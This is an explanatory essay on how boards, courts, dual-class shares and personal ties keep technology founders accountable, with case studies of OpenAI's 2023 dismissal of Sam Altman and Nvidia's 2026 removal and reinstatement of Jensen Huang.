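# Keeping the founders of powerful technology companies accountable: formal governance compared with family, friends and outside commitments

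## What accountability means and what founders can get wrong

The founder of a technology company often has more power over it than any later chief executive will. Founders pick the first employees and investors, often keep a large block of the shares, and usually sit on the board that supervises them. When a product affects many people besides its buyers, as artificial intelligence (AI) does, those people have a stake in whether the founder's judgement stays sound. Two things can protect them. Formal governance consists of boards, shareholder votes, trusts, regulators and courts, which can bind a founder against their will. Personal grounding is the steadying effect that family, friends and commitments independent of the company have on a leader. The question is which of the two the public should rely on.

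Observers of Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have hoped that both formal governance and family would keep him accountable. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within a week. In February 2025 he became a father. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he’s a dad now* (Smith, 2025) reports his remark that many people had welcomed the child because they expected him to make better decisions "for humanity as a whole". Altman himself promised less, saying that he had wanted to get it right before the birth and still did.

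### Who answers to whom in a company

Formally, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the company and reports to the board. A founder may at once be a large shareholder who votes for the directors, one of the directors, and the chief executive they supervise.

Start-up boards used to grow as companies raised money. Jennifer Fan, a law professor at LMU Loyola Law School, told Blanding in *Governing the Wild West of AI* that the lead investor in each round would ask for a seat, and outside experts would join as the company matured. Many newer backers, such as hedge funds, mutual funds and the investment arms of large technology firms, do not insist on a seat. Companies also stay private for longer, which delays the board committees they would once have set up before going public. A founder can now raise enormous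 sums while few people have the standing to object.

### Accountability, step by step

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "accountable", which means little more than "well behaved" and is too vague for comparing a board with a marriage.

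Several of these conditions are loose. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. The consequences only need to be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being answerable from merely passing on information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

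The definition also excludes transparency. A founder who publishes a long essay on the dangers of their own product has not accounted to anyone unless a particular person can question them about it. Control is a broader idea than accountability because it includes orders, financial incentives and laws, which can steer conduct in advance without anyone having to explain anything. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect a bad verdict often adjust beforehand. Bovens had European officials in mind, so applying his scheme to founders stretches it, but none of the seven elements he lists requires the actor to hold public office.

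Much of it fits a marriage. A spouse can question a founder at any time and on any subject. The founder's duty to answer is moral rather than legal, but *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same steps, counts moral and practical obligations alongside formal ones. A spouse's disapproval is also a consequence that most people would try to avoid. But a spouse knows roughly what the founder chooses to mention about the company at home, and cannot remove the founder from office. Directors, by contrast, have a formal claim to an account of the business and can end the founder's employment. However, they meet only from time to time, depend on management for most of what they read, and may be the last to notice that the founder has stopped sleeping or listening to other people.

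*Public Accountability* (Bovens, 2005) counts account-giving as public only if citizens can observe it or at least get access to it. A founder's board meetings and conversations with family and friends are both closed, so neither qualifies. The same chapter allows God or one's own conscience to serve as a forum, but a founder who answered to their own conscience would be both giving the account and judging it.

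In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) later distinguished accountability as a mechanism, the relationship described so far, from accountability as a virtue. The virtue is a person's willingness to act in a transparent, fair and equitable way. The mechanism is an arrangement through which somebody else can call that person to account after the fact. A founder whom nobody has the power to remove may still behave admirably, which satisfies the virtue but leaves a serious gap in the mechanism. Another founder may work under an attentive board and still behave badly until the board finds out.

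Accountability as a virtue is harder to define than accountability as a mechanism, because people disagree about what the virtue requires. Bovens illustrates this with an argument from around 1940 between two scholars of administration. Herman Finer thought a civil servant's highest virtue was obedience to the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich wanted responsiveness to "commonly felt needs and wants". Similarly, some would call a founder good for obeying the shareholders, others for defying them on the public's behalf, so two people can agree that character is what matters and still want opposite traits. Bovens sees the mechanism as a way of keeping officials "on the virtuous path", but in his scheme it is only a possible cause of good conduct, and researchers still have to establish whether a given mechanism has that effect.

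### Three failures

Executive myopia means focusing too narrowly on the near future (the next quarter or the next race) or on the people inside the company. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes executives who acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. This is probably an example of myopia, but an executive who believes a rival would do worse may race while fully aware of the danger.

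Mission drift is the gradual replacement of a company's stated purpose with another, usually profit or growth. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab and became a commercial leader with a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. According to Smith, Altman's supporters count this change among his achievements. There is rarely a single decision to object to when a company drifts. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, discussed this letter alongside an admission by Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

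Unchecked personal influence is power over the company, its technology or public life that a founder can use without anyone being able to refuse. Amodei described an extreme case in an essay covered by Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), warning that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their millions of users. A more ordinary case is a board that defers to the founder. Fan told Blanding that directors do this instead of asking whether a decision is right, and are unlikely to object while the expected returns are large.

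A frank friend might well cure myopia. No friend, however frank, cures unchecked influence, because the founder remains free to ignore the advice.

### The case for rules

Madison made the classic argument against relying on character in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. He considered elections the primary control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He proposed giving each officeholder the means and the motive to resist the others, so that one person's ambition would check another's. He saw the same policy at work in human affairs "private as well as public", so the argument extends easily to companies. He also argued that the members of each branch should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others,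 and should not depend on them for their pay. A board fails both tests if the founder chose its members and can influence their fees.

Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, applies the argument to AI. She points out that nobody bases food safety on the hope that a chief executive cares about salmonella. Her best point is that even real virtue at the top is a temporary safeguard, because a responsible chief executive can leave, a cautious one can change their mind, and investors can start to demand something else.

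It is also hard to recognise from outside. Fan's examples include Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both appealed to people partly through moral language. Holmes promised to revolutionise medicine and filled her board with famous people with no background in health. Bankman-Fried pledged to give his fortune away while embezzling from his own exchange.

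Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk should face personal legal consequences, beyond any penalty for their companies. The usual obstacle is that so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame, and courts often pursue the organisation instead. Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands. A founder who insists on making the important decisions personally is easier to single out.

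Amodei has supported formal rules, at least in public. Rogelberg records that when a television interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In August 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him in favour of rules that would "institutionally constrain the power of the frontier AI companies", along with a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Critics doubt his motive. When Anthropic publicised an AI-run cyberattack in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the people raising the alarm wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that would benefit them by shutting out open competitors. His objection is also about character, which suggests that character remains an issue even when people are discussing rules.

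### The case for character, and for founders

Madison recognized that rules need people to run them. On June 20, 1788, he told the Virginia convention debating the constitution that if the people had no virtue, "no form of government can render us secure". His remark supports defenders of character to that extent. But he went on to say that his confidence lay in the people who choose the rulers, not in the rulers. The corporate equivalent would be confidence in the shareholders and directors who choose a chief executive, and a founder who controls the votes also controls that choice.

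Boardroom practice supports the first half of his point. In a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times in 2024, Jason Baumgarten of the headhunters Spencer Stuart said that a company can successfully become less dependent on its founder only if the founder wants it to. He recalled one well-known founder who asked for directors who would give the company their best thinking, and another who wanted "mostly decent people" who would not make the job more difficult. Both could have followed every rule on board composition and still ended up with very different boards.

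A bolder defence holds that founders have better judgement than the people placed over them. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, named it in *Founder Mode* (2024), which starts from a talk by Brian Chesky of Airbnb, who had followed the standard advice to hire good people and give them room, with disastrous results. Graham calls the standard approach "manager mode", in which the chief executive tells a handful of direct reports what to do and treats everything beneath them as a black box. In founder mode, the chief executive bypasses those reports and deals directly with people at any level, as Steve Jobs did at Apple with a yearly retreat for the 100 people he considered most important, whatever their rank. The argument is that this gives the chief executive better information. A leader quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Amplify the Advantages of Working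 at a Founder-Led Company* asks how anyone can know that employees are doing a good job without being "in the details".

The idea has since spread beyond founders. Shontell (2026), in *Why the AI age calls for 'founder mode'*, uses the term for any hands-on leader who acts on conviction and moves quickly, and thinks AI makes such leaders more necessary. Research on public bodies lends this side some support. Bovens reports warnings that heavy scrutiny can make managers less enterprising, and that people who are inspected often get better at satisfying inspectors without getting better at their work.

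Graham's evidence is thin, though, because it consists mostly of what successful founders told him. Founders whose companies went bankrupt under the same approach were presumably not at the event. Karpf's *Paul Graham and the Cult of the Founder* interprets the essay as praise for founders as a special kind of person to whom everyone else owes deference. Graham predicts in a footnote that founders will use the term as an excuse for failing to delegate. He also concedes that the manager's approach at least limits the damage a bad chief executive can do.

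Much of founder mode is compatible with accountability. It concerns how a founder deals with the people below, and a chief executive can talk to engineers five levels down and still answer to a board. The conflict is in one passage, where Graham says that people whom everyone contradicts should normally assume they are mistaken, but makes an exception for founders. He argues that investors who have never founded anything do not know how founders should run companies, and that senior executives are skilled at misleading founders. He may be right about particular founders, but a founder who has lost perspective would find the advice just as convincing, because either kind of founder would feel that they were right.

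Neither side can settle the matter in general, since a weak board may restrain a founder less than a stubborn friend does. Four questions allow a comparison of any board, trust, court or marriage with any other:

- What can the people involved see? A director sees the accounts and whatever management puts in the board papers. A spouse sees the founder's moods, and little of the accounts.
- Whom do they answer to? Directors answer to shareholders, which is a poor safeguard if the founder holds most of the votes. A friend answers to nobody, and may want to stay a friend.
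- What can they impose? The range runs from an awkward evening to dismissal or prison.
- Can the founder switch the arrangement off? A founder can stop returning a friend's calls, replace a director, or hold dual-class shares, whose extra votes defeat other shareholders' objections. A court is much harder to get rid of.

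## Boards: questioning a founder and dismissing one

A board legally employs a founder who serves as chief executive and can dismiss them, but at Nvidia and OpenAI, founders who left were back within two weeks. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that a chief executive who fails to satisfy the directors "is let go", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (2026). That November, Huang resigned while his directors were considering whether to remove him, and 11 days later they voted unanimously to take him back. OpenAI's directors had dismissed co-founder Sam Altman three years earlier, and he returned within a week.

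### What directors can do

Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are, may inspect any company record that bears on their duties. If managers refuse, a court will order them to hand it over. The usual obstacle is that directors don't know what to ask for. For example, a director who has never heard of a customer has no reason to request its file.

Directors also set the chief executive's pay, but this gives them little leverage over a celebrated founder. Huang owned 3.58% of Nvidia in March 2026, worth about $140 billion at the company's valuation of roughly $4 trillion, so no bonus could matter much to him. OpenAI's directors had almost no pay to withhold from Altman, who told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he held no shares in the company and earned enough to get health insurance.

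If directors suspect misconduct, they can commission an investigation. They usually form a committee of independent directors, meaning directors with no tie to management strong enough to bias their judgement. The committee hires outside lawyers because the company's own lawyers work for the chief executive. The outside lawyers read messages, interview employees and report to the committee, which decides how much to publish. This can take months, and a founder who stays in office during that time still has authority over most of the witnesses.

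Dismissing a founder is legally the simplest step. Nvidia's bylaws allow a majority of its 11 directors to remove the chief executive with or without cause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting*). Some founders' shares carry enough extra votes for them to replace the directors before being dismissed, but Huang's shares carry one vote each.

Boards remove founders more often than the famous cases suggest. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. Four out of five founders who gave up the job were forced to. Those were mostly young companies whose investors sat on the board, and outsiders cared little who ran them. Removing a founder is harder when customers,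 staff and investors believe the founder is irreplaceable.

### The duty of oversight

Shareholders can sue directors who fail in their duty of oversight. This duty is known as Caremark, after a 1996 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery about a healthcare company whose payments to doctors had cost it about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management and Tian (2026) explain in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they never try in good faith to monitor the company's main risks, or if they knowingly disregard warning signs. Because the breach is one of loyalty, a Delaware company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages for it, as it can for carelessness.

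For two decades the rule had little effect. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries sued after its products caused a deadly listeria outbreak. A lower court dismissed the claims against the directors, but Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. According to the complaint, managers had repeatedly received positive tests for listeria, but the directors heard nothing about them. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that this showed what managers had done, but the duty required the directors themselves to make an effort.

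Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery let the case proceed. The judge also found it plausible that the directors had ignored a red flag by treating the first crash largely as a public-relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The money went to Boeing because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf.

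Such suits rarely succeed. William Allen, the judge in the 1996 case, called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that directors did a poor job. They usually have to make a convincing initial case from minutes and other board documents before they can question anybody under oath, and courts dismiss most suits at that stage. Those that survive nearly always settle. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors of Meta settled one in July 2025, on the second day of a trial over users' privacy. Blue Bell's directors also settled, so neither of the two landmark cases ended in a verdict that directors had done wrong.

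A board that responds to a warning is fairly safe from liability, even if its response is clumsy. In 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against the directors of McDonald's, who had responded to sexual harassment complaints by hiring consultants and revising company policies. Sonnenfeld and Tian therefore go too far when they write that a board must watch for risks itself even when they were unforeseeable, since the Blue Bell ruling requires directors only to try to monitor risks. This duty gives directors a strong reason to set up a committee and keep minutes, but less reason to ask a founder awkward questions.

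### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business. Unusually, they answered to its mission, which was to make AI benefit humanity, rather than to investors. The board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

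The directors gave almost no warning and no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of Altman's dismissal shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, while the directors named a second interim chief executive to replace the one they had appointed on Friday. On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take up the offer unless the board resigned.

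The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and said publicly that he regretted his part. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This may have been a fair reading of their mandate, but hardly anyone at the company accepted it. By the night of November 21, Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

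The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It criticised the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. In Bovens's terms, the board had imposed a consequence without first asking for an account.

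Sutskever described where the directors had got their information in an October 2025 deposition, given in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company. He said that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked it with the other people concerned. He said he had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered the removal for at least a year, waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. He also thought that the directors had rushed the process and lacked experience.

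These are one colleague's allegations, and in November 2026 Stokel-Walker still described the dynamics behind the dismissal as contested. If Sutskever's account is right, OpenAI's directors learned the most important things about their chief executive from his subordinates, in secret. Other boards can rely on getting such information only if a senior manager is willing to take the same risk.

### Nvidia, November 2026

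Nvidia's board was more conventional. All its directors except Huang counted as independent, and one served as lead independent director. Its trouble began with a customer, Megaspeed. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that this obscure Singapore company had spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips and was suspected of helping China get around American export restrictions. Nvidia said that a review had found no evidence of diversion.

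In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a company's share price falls), alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Huang and the head of Megaspeed. On October 29 the Times reported that US intelligence believed the same executive was a Chinese asset. A company spokesperson responded that the diversion claims had been debunked and that the relationship was not unusual. Huang described the dealings with Megaspeed as normal. Sonnenfeld and Tian, who set out this chronology, call what followed "a troubling sequence of events".

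On Sunday, November 8, Huang admitted in NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company* that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he apologised to employees and his family. Nvidia announced that its board was opening an independent investigation in light of reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The directors also expressed confidence in him. Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* that the board had no chair at that point and the company had no chief compliance officer.

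The confidence lasted three days. On Wednesday, November 11, the Times cited five people who had worked at Nvidia as saying that Huang had also had a relationship with an executive who reported directly to him. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was preparing to remove him, and the board met that night. On Thursday, two weeks after the Times report about Chinese intelligence, he resigned as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement and thanked him for "immeasurable contributions". Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993 and a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the first chair in the board's history.

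On November 17 Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Over the following week, AI shares sold off sharply, and Musk and many other technology founders lobbied for Huang's return (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On Sunday, November 22, President Donald Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board did so the next morning, and by midday the shares had risen roughly 34%.

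Nvidia said that the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead". They were also confident, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk. Jones remained chair. The board had by then set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer.

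Several inquiries are continuing. The independent directors have promised to finish their investigation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites. Trump said that the FBI was investigating Huang's romantic and business ties to the Megaspeed executive, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*. After the reinstatement, Orton reports, Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government knew of nothing illegal that Huang had done. Members of Congress and several states are asking whether Nvidia skirted export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.

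House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. There he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied ever giving the Megaspeed executive confidential information and said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. If the committee issues them, the directors will have to account for their own conduct.

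### What the directors and the family could see

Judging by what is public, Nvidia's board reacted to the press. It announced its investigation ten days after the Times report on Chinese intelligence, on the day that Huang admitted the affair. He left the day after the report about his subordinate. When Culper published its allegations in May, the board took no public step. As a short seller, Culper had a motive to exaggerate, so the directors had good reason to be sceptical. But the allegation concerned their own chief executive and a customer already under suspicion, and they could have started by asking him about it. They could also have demanded any company document, which the reporters had no right to see.

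The directors may have asked in private. Companies reveal little about what happens in their boardrooms, and Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed". Sonnenfeld and Tian list the questions whose answers would settle the matter: who carried out the review that cleared Megaspeed, whether the reviewers reported to independent directors or to management, and whether any director knew that the chief executive had a personal relationship with an executive of the customer under review. The minutes should show whether the board discussed any of this, and Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect them.

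The answers would also determine how exposed the directors are under the duty of oversight. Export control is plainly a central risk for Nvidia, because the government forbids it to sell its best products to China. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has a global team devoted to export control, but that is similar to the defence that failed for Blue Bell, because it describes the work of managers, not directors. The review of Megaspeed was at least some response, and if the directors asked for it, or at least read and questioned it, a court would probably find that they had tried to oversee the risk. Nobody has yet shown that Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers, and no court has ruled on the board's conduct.

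Once the directors acted publicly, they had outside counsel in place after two days and a new chief executive after four. That speed in November makes it less likely that they had stayed quiet since May because they lacked the means to act.

A long marriage and children do not reliably keep a founder from misconduct. If the misconduct is an affair, his wife is unlikely to learn of it early, because people generally hide an affair from their spouse first. When she and the directors both depend on him for information, he can evade both safeguards by keeping one secret.

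One case cannot show that marriage has no steadying effect, because nobody knows what Huang would have done if he had not been married. The affairs are a side issue for the public, as Senator Elizabeth Warren says in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), where she accuses Huang of having raised profits for years at the expense of national security. A spouse at home would have had little chance of noticing a problem with export licences. When Huang returned to the company, he said he was grateful above all for his family's love and support. Such support may well help a founder through a crisis, but it does not give his family the power to stop him.

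### Why neither dismissal lasted

Both companies needed people who sided with the founder. At OpenAI these were the staff, who could have rebuilt the company inside Microsoft within weeks. At Nvidia the pressure came from investors, other founders and the president, and there was no comparable revolt. The board could have refused to bring the founder back, but that would have been expensive. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, went further and told Nolan that the board "had no choice but to bring him back".

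Nvidia's board faced market pressure both to remove Jensen Huang and to keep him. By Stanciuc's estimate, the company was on course to lose about $600 billion in value between the start of the investigation and the night the directors met. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reports that the investigation had made a few customers uneasy and that at least one had put a purchase on hold. Keeping Huang therefore looked costly. But the shares fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading on the news that he might leave, and fell again after he left. A board guided by the share price would struggle to keep to any decision in such a week.

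The board caused part of this cost itself, because Huang had led the company for 33 years without a succession plan. Huang said on the January podcast that "there will never be one like me". Founders have good reason to encourage this belief, and a board that doesn't challenge it weakens its own power to dismiss them. Directors can prepare a successor years before any crisis. OpenAI's directors had not done so either, and they appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

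Both boards also said little about their reasons. OpenAI's directors offered a single phrase about candour, and Nvidia's announcement did not mention the affair, the investigation or Megaspeed. Lawyers often advise such silence, since anything a board says can end up in a lawsuit. But the founders' supporters were free to speak, and a decision is hard to defend without explaining it. Neither board had the findings of a finished inquiry to explain. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman before anyone had investigated. Nvidia's board parted with Huang and then reinstated him while its own lawyers were still investigating, and any employee they interview will again be working for him.

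In June 2017, after months of scandals and an outside investigation of Uber's workplace culture, five of the company's largest investors demanded that Travis Kalanick resign as chief executive. He did, and he never got the job back. The people whose money Uber needed wanted him out, whereas most of their counterparts at OpenAI and Nvidia wanted the founder in charge.

The Nvidia reversal may not have been a failure of accountability. Directors answer to shareholders, and the shareholders made their view unusually clear. But the alarm was about national security, and that risk falls mainly on people who own no Nvidia shares. The board relied on the government's assurance about it, which was partly reasonable because directors cannot read intelligence files. However, the administration giving that assurance already favoured Huang's return. Trump had publicly asked for it the day before the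 vote and afterwards took credit for it. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang told the Senate that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

OpenAI's board had a duty to protect humanity, and shareholders could not vote it out, so in theory it was freer than almost any other board to dismiss a chief executive. But the people it was meant to protect had no way to help it, while the staff could resign and Microsoft could hire them. The directors still had legal authority over the company, but it was about to lose its staff.

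Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, which other directors will have noticed. Nvidia's directors kept their seats, their investigation, their chair and their new committee, but their reputation has suffered. AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) describes them as joining Huang at the centre of attention after an 11-day "period of disorder". Huang and the directors now know that the board can remove him and that it will come under enormous pressure to take him back, so the directors may be slower to act next time.

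### Character or structure

Commentators disagreed about what had gone wrong at Nvidia. Some founders thought the mistake was having a board with any power. Pavel Durov of the messaging service Telegram wrote that Huang had "made a rookie mistake" by having one. Paul Graham, the author of *Founder Mode*, wrote that everyone in technology thought the board was wrong, and that the directors themselves were "not in tech". That description doesn't fit the board's chair, who had run Synopsys and had been a technology executive and investor for more than 30 years.

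Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026), in *Nvidia’s tutorial on genuine good governance*, reject this view but are nearly as scornful of experts who blame structure. They blame the failure on the chief executive's poor judgement and the "faulty character and faulty process of board oversight", rather than its formal mechanics. They criticise Charles Elson of the University of Delaware for blaming dual-class shares, which Nvidia does not have, and Richard Leblanc of York University for proposing an independent chair when Nvidia already had a lead independent director.

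They are right about dual-class shares as an explanation of what happened at Nvidia. But Elson was quoted as hoping the affair would lead to "a real reconsideration" of such shares at public companies in general, which makes sense if Nvidia is the contrast. Its directors could at least consider removing a founder who held less than 4% of the votes, and the question would hardly have arisen at a company where the founder controls the votes.

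Nvidia's experience suggests that appointing an independent chair does not solve the problem. The company appointed one on November 12. Five days later he ruled out Huang's return, and six days after that he announced that Huang was coming back. An independent chair can set the agenda and speak for the directors when they are discussing the chief executive, which might have helped in May, but having one did not help much against pressure from the stock market and the White House.

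Sonnenfeld's group also misjudged the strength of those forces. On November 17 they wrote that Nvidia's strong results proved "once and for all" that it did not need Huang, and that Jones had definitely ruled out his return. They may have been right about the business, since Kress had raised Nvidia's forecasts and impressed investors on the earnings call. But enough shareholders disagreed, and even directors of the best character would have had to deal with them.

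Process and structure are harder to separate than the argument suggests. Sonnenfeld and Tian cite Blue Bell and Boeing as warnings because one board had no system for overseeing food safety and the other had no committee for aircraft safety, but these are gaps in structure. A committee makes somebody responsible for asking the question and puts it on the agenda even when everybody admires the founder. It cannot make its members press a founder who has made their shareholders rich. Directors also find this harder when they are the founder's friends, even if they meet the company's definition of independence.

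Nvidia's own remedies are nearly all structural. The most useful may be that its new chief compliance officer will report to the board's governance committee. At OpenAI, information about the chief executive reached the outside directors through a secret memo. A compliance officer who reports to directors can bring them bad news as part of the job, as long as they are willing to hear it and the founder cannot have the officer removed.

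## Voting shares: how a founder becomes impossible to remove

Nvidia's directors could force Jensen Huang out in November 2026 because he held too few votes to replace them. Mark Zuckerberg, co-founder and chief executive of Meta, and Elon Musk, founder and chief executive of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, do not face this risk. Both companies have dual-class shares, which give one class, usually the founder's, more votes per share than the class sold to the public. Typically, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each and the founder keeps Class B shares with ten, though a Class B share earns no more money than a Class A share.

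When Google listed this way in 2004, dual-class companies made up 3% of American stock-market debuts, according to Aran and Pollman in *Ousted*. By 2017–2019, founder-controlled companies with more than one class of shares made up 19% on their own. Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, put all dual-class listings at a record 36% in the first half of 2026.

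### How few shares a founder needs

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, and each of those shares carries k votes. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − s, with one vote per share. The founder casts ks votes out of a total of ks + 1 − s, so:

founder's share of the vote = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If a founder owns a fraction s of the company's shares, with k votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has a majority when ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. A founder just above it can outvote the owners of the other 90% or so of the company, including in board elections.

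The formula assumes that the founder owns all the high-vote shares and no others, and that everybody votes. The first assumption is nearly true of Meta, where Zuckerberg holds 99.8% of the Class B shares and hardly any Class A, according to the ownership table in the company's *2026 Proxy Statement*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts his stake at 13.4%, for which the formula gives 1.34/(1.34 + 0.866), or about 61% of the votes. The table gives 60.8%. Many small shareholders never vote, so the formula understates a founder's power.

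At ten votes a share, Huang's 3.58% of Nvidia would have given him 27% of the votes. He would have been by far the largest voter, as Vanguard and BlackRock each held a little over 7% of the company. But he would still have needed allies to replace the directors. He would have needed about 27 votes a share to hold a majority on his own.

Some companies have gone beyond ten votes. Palantir's founders hold a special class of shares that guarantees them at least 49.99% of the vote, Aran and Pollman report, and a single share will give Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% on most matters. Companies can also issue shares with no votes. Meta, then called Facebook, proposed this in 2016 and dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued, but it now plans to issue non-voting shares next year. If a fraction n of a company's shares has no vote, the founder's threshold falls to (1 − n)/(k + 1). With half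 the shares non-voting and ten votes on each of the founder's, about 4.5% of the company is enough.

### SpaceX after its listing

SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion in its June 2026 initial public offering, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) imply that Musk kept about 46% of the company. The formula would give him 90% of the vote, but he has 82.3% because other people own some of the Class B shares and some of his shares are Class A.

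A 46% holder would be very hard to outvote even if every share had one vote. SpaceX's charter protects Musk further by letting Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds about 91.6% of the class, so Whitehead and Nash conclude that he could be removed only if he voted for it himself.

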